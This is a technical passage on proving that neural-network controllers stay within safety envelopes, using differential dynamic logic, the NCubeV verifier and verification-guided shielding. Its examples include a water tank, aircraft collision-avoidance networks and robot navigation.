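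Time windows are difficult to handle because they may span several parts of a program. Suppose the tank's level must stay at or below 9 litres for 10 seconds while a program first fills the tank and then drains it. If filling takes 4 seconds, the proof must show that the level stays within the limit for those 4 seconds and for the first 6 seconds of draining. Since the filling time may vary, the proof rules add a clock q that runs while the tank fills, and the proof must then cover the first 10 − q seconds of draining.

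In this logic, a requirement applies only to runs at least as long as its time window, so a program whose runs all end within 2 seconds satisfies every requirement about the next 8 seconds. An engineer therefore has to check that the model has long enough runs. An ordinary dL proof similarly means little if the model has no runs.

The logic covers "always" and "eventually" with time windows but cannot nest them, so it cannot express the tank's response rule directly. The tank's current envelope also allows the controller to break that rule by holding the level at 9 forever. To prove a deadline, the engineer would have to require the controller to drain the tank. Ahmad and Jeannin prove that their rules are sound, so anything derived with them is true of the model.

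### Proving that the network obeys the monitor

A controller monitor can also become the requirement for a proof about the network, made before the system runs. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, call this method VerSAILLE. If g is the network, J the invariant and M the controller monitor, the condition to prove is:

for every state s, if J(s) holds, then M(s, g(s)) holds

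For the tank this means −1 ≤ g(x) ≤ (10 − x)/2 at every level x from 0 to 10. If the tank starts inside the invariant, the envelope permits the network's action, so the invariant holds at the next cycle and the argument repeats. The system therefore never reaches other states, and the proof need not cover them. Teuber and colleagues prove that the envelope's safety guarantee then holds for the network for an unlimited time.

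A tiny network shows what the proof has to establish. ReLU neurons, a common kind, output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron, the network

g(x) = 1 − 0.5·max(0, x − 8)

fills at full speed up to level 8 and then reduces the flow to 0 at level 10. It meets the condition everywhere, because above level 8 it follows the limit exactly. Now suppose that training moved the bend to 8.5 and made the slope steeper, so that the flow still reaches 0 at level 10. This network breaks the condition at every level between 8 and 10. At level 9 it chooses a flow of about 0.67, which would overfill the tank by a third of a litre.

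For larger networks a verifier has to do this search. Standard tools accept only linear conditions in a simple form, while stopping distances contain squares. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool, NCubeV, which works as follows:

1. It divides the states into regions and, for each one, collects the outputs that would be unsafe. For the aircraft networks described below, rewriting the condition in the usual way could have produced up to 39 trillion cases, while this method produced about 19,000.
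2. It replaces the curved limits with straight segments that err on the side of caution, and passes each region to a standard verifier.
3. If the verifier reports an unsafe input, the tool checks whether it is real. Around any input, a ReLU network is just a linear formula, so the tool can substitute that formula for the network and test the exact condition.

The last step removes false alarms, so the tool reports a network as unsafe exactly when it has an unsafe input. The same kind of search found thousands of unsafe regions in the highway networks.

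### What the verifier found

The largest case study concerns networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. There is a separate network for each previous advisory, each with six layers of 45 neurons. The safety condition comes from an existing dL proof. Teuber and colleagues checked all the networks for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, but left out the advisory that reports no conflict.

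| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes | None |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | Unsafe | 5.5 hours | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more | Unsafe | 5.2 hours | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.1 hours | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.9 hours | 11,323 |
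| Strengthen descent to at least 2,500 | Unsafe | 3.7 hours | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 | Unsafe | 4.5 hours | 7,846 |

The long times are for finding every unsafe region. Finding the first one took between 2 minutes and about an hour and a half. In one case, a network's advice to the pilot changed from climb to descend, and the aircraft came dangerously close 6 seconds later. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, a partial search also found unsafe inputs for the two networks that had safe results.

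In a smaller study of cruise control, the tool took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and on how finely the tool approximated the curves. In another study, a network steered an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, and Teuber and colleagues discovered only through verification that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because it could not handle some unlikely gusts.

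If the proof succeeds for the whole invariant, the controller monitor will never reject an action as long as the plant follows the model, so the system can run without the monitor. However, the proof must be redone after retraining, and it assumes that the network computes with exact numbers and receives the true state. Since evaluating a ModelPlex formula takes almost no computation, there is little to gain from removing the monitor. The proof is more useful as evidence that the network will not depend on its fallback. If the proof fails, the list of unsafe regions shows where to retrain.

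### Running the shield only where the proof fails

Some shields take so much computation that switching them off is worthwhile. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used the shields that Rodríguez and colleagues developed for numerical rules, and encoded 1,000 formulas in each. They trained more than 250 networks for each of two navigation tasks. In the simpler task, Particle World, the five best networks had no collisions in 100 trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. The shield ran at every step and prevented collisions, but it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

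Their method divides the possible inputs before the system runs. A fast program splits them into regions and samples each one to estimate whether the network is safe there. The verifier Marabou then tries to prove that the regions that look safe are safe, and the method treats any region it can't prove as unsafe. In Particle World this left about 60,000 unsafe regions, too many to search quickly at every step, so the method merges neighbouring ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which adds running time but doesn't make the system less safe. During operation, the shield runs only if the current input falls in an unsafe region.

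The table compares the computing time with that of the same network without a shield. The ranges cover five networks for each task.

| Task | Shield always on | Shield on only in unsafe regions | Share of steps with the shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times as long | 13 to 21.5 times as long | 29% to 45% |
| Mapless Navigation (a robot with only local sensors) | 4.4 to 4.8 times as long | 1.5 to 3.6 times as long | 1% to 62% |

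The method reduced the time by 20% to 71%. For Particle World, the proofs took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per network on a cluster with 160 processors. In Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues used sampling instead of proofs to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

Leaving the shield off is sound only if the proof covers the shield's test, including the state the next action leads to. Some rules also depend on past events. For example, if an open valve must stay open for three seconds, the program has to keep counting those seconds while the shield is off, and the proof has to cover every possible count.

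### Network size and errors in the model

Teuber and colleagues verified networks of up to 270 neurons and report that comparable work with unlimited-time guarantees had not gone beyond 30. Other verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but only for tiny parts of the input space. In the worst case, verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Verification-guided shielding has the same limit, but it can use the shield wherever a proof fails, which means running it all the time if the verifier can prove nothing.

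A network that receives camera images raises another problem, because the condition refers to distances and speeds, not pixels. To verify such a network, an engineer would have to describe mathematically which images can occur in each state. A run-time check avoids this task by relying on a detector.

Neither kind of proof protects against a wrong model. When the inlet leaks, the verified network with its bend at 8 overfills the tank, which the controller monitor also allowed. Corsi and colleagues list the need to know the environment's dynamics among the limitations of their work.

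An engineer who expects a leak of 0.1 litres a second can lower the limit by that amount before verifying the network. The network with its bend at 8 then fails the proof, but one with the same slope and a bend at 7.8 passes. A larger leak would still overfill the tank, so the model monitor is useful even for a network that has passed every proof.
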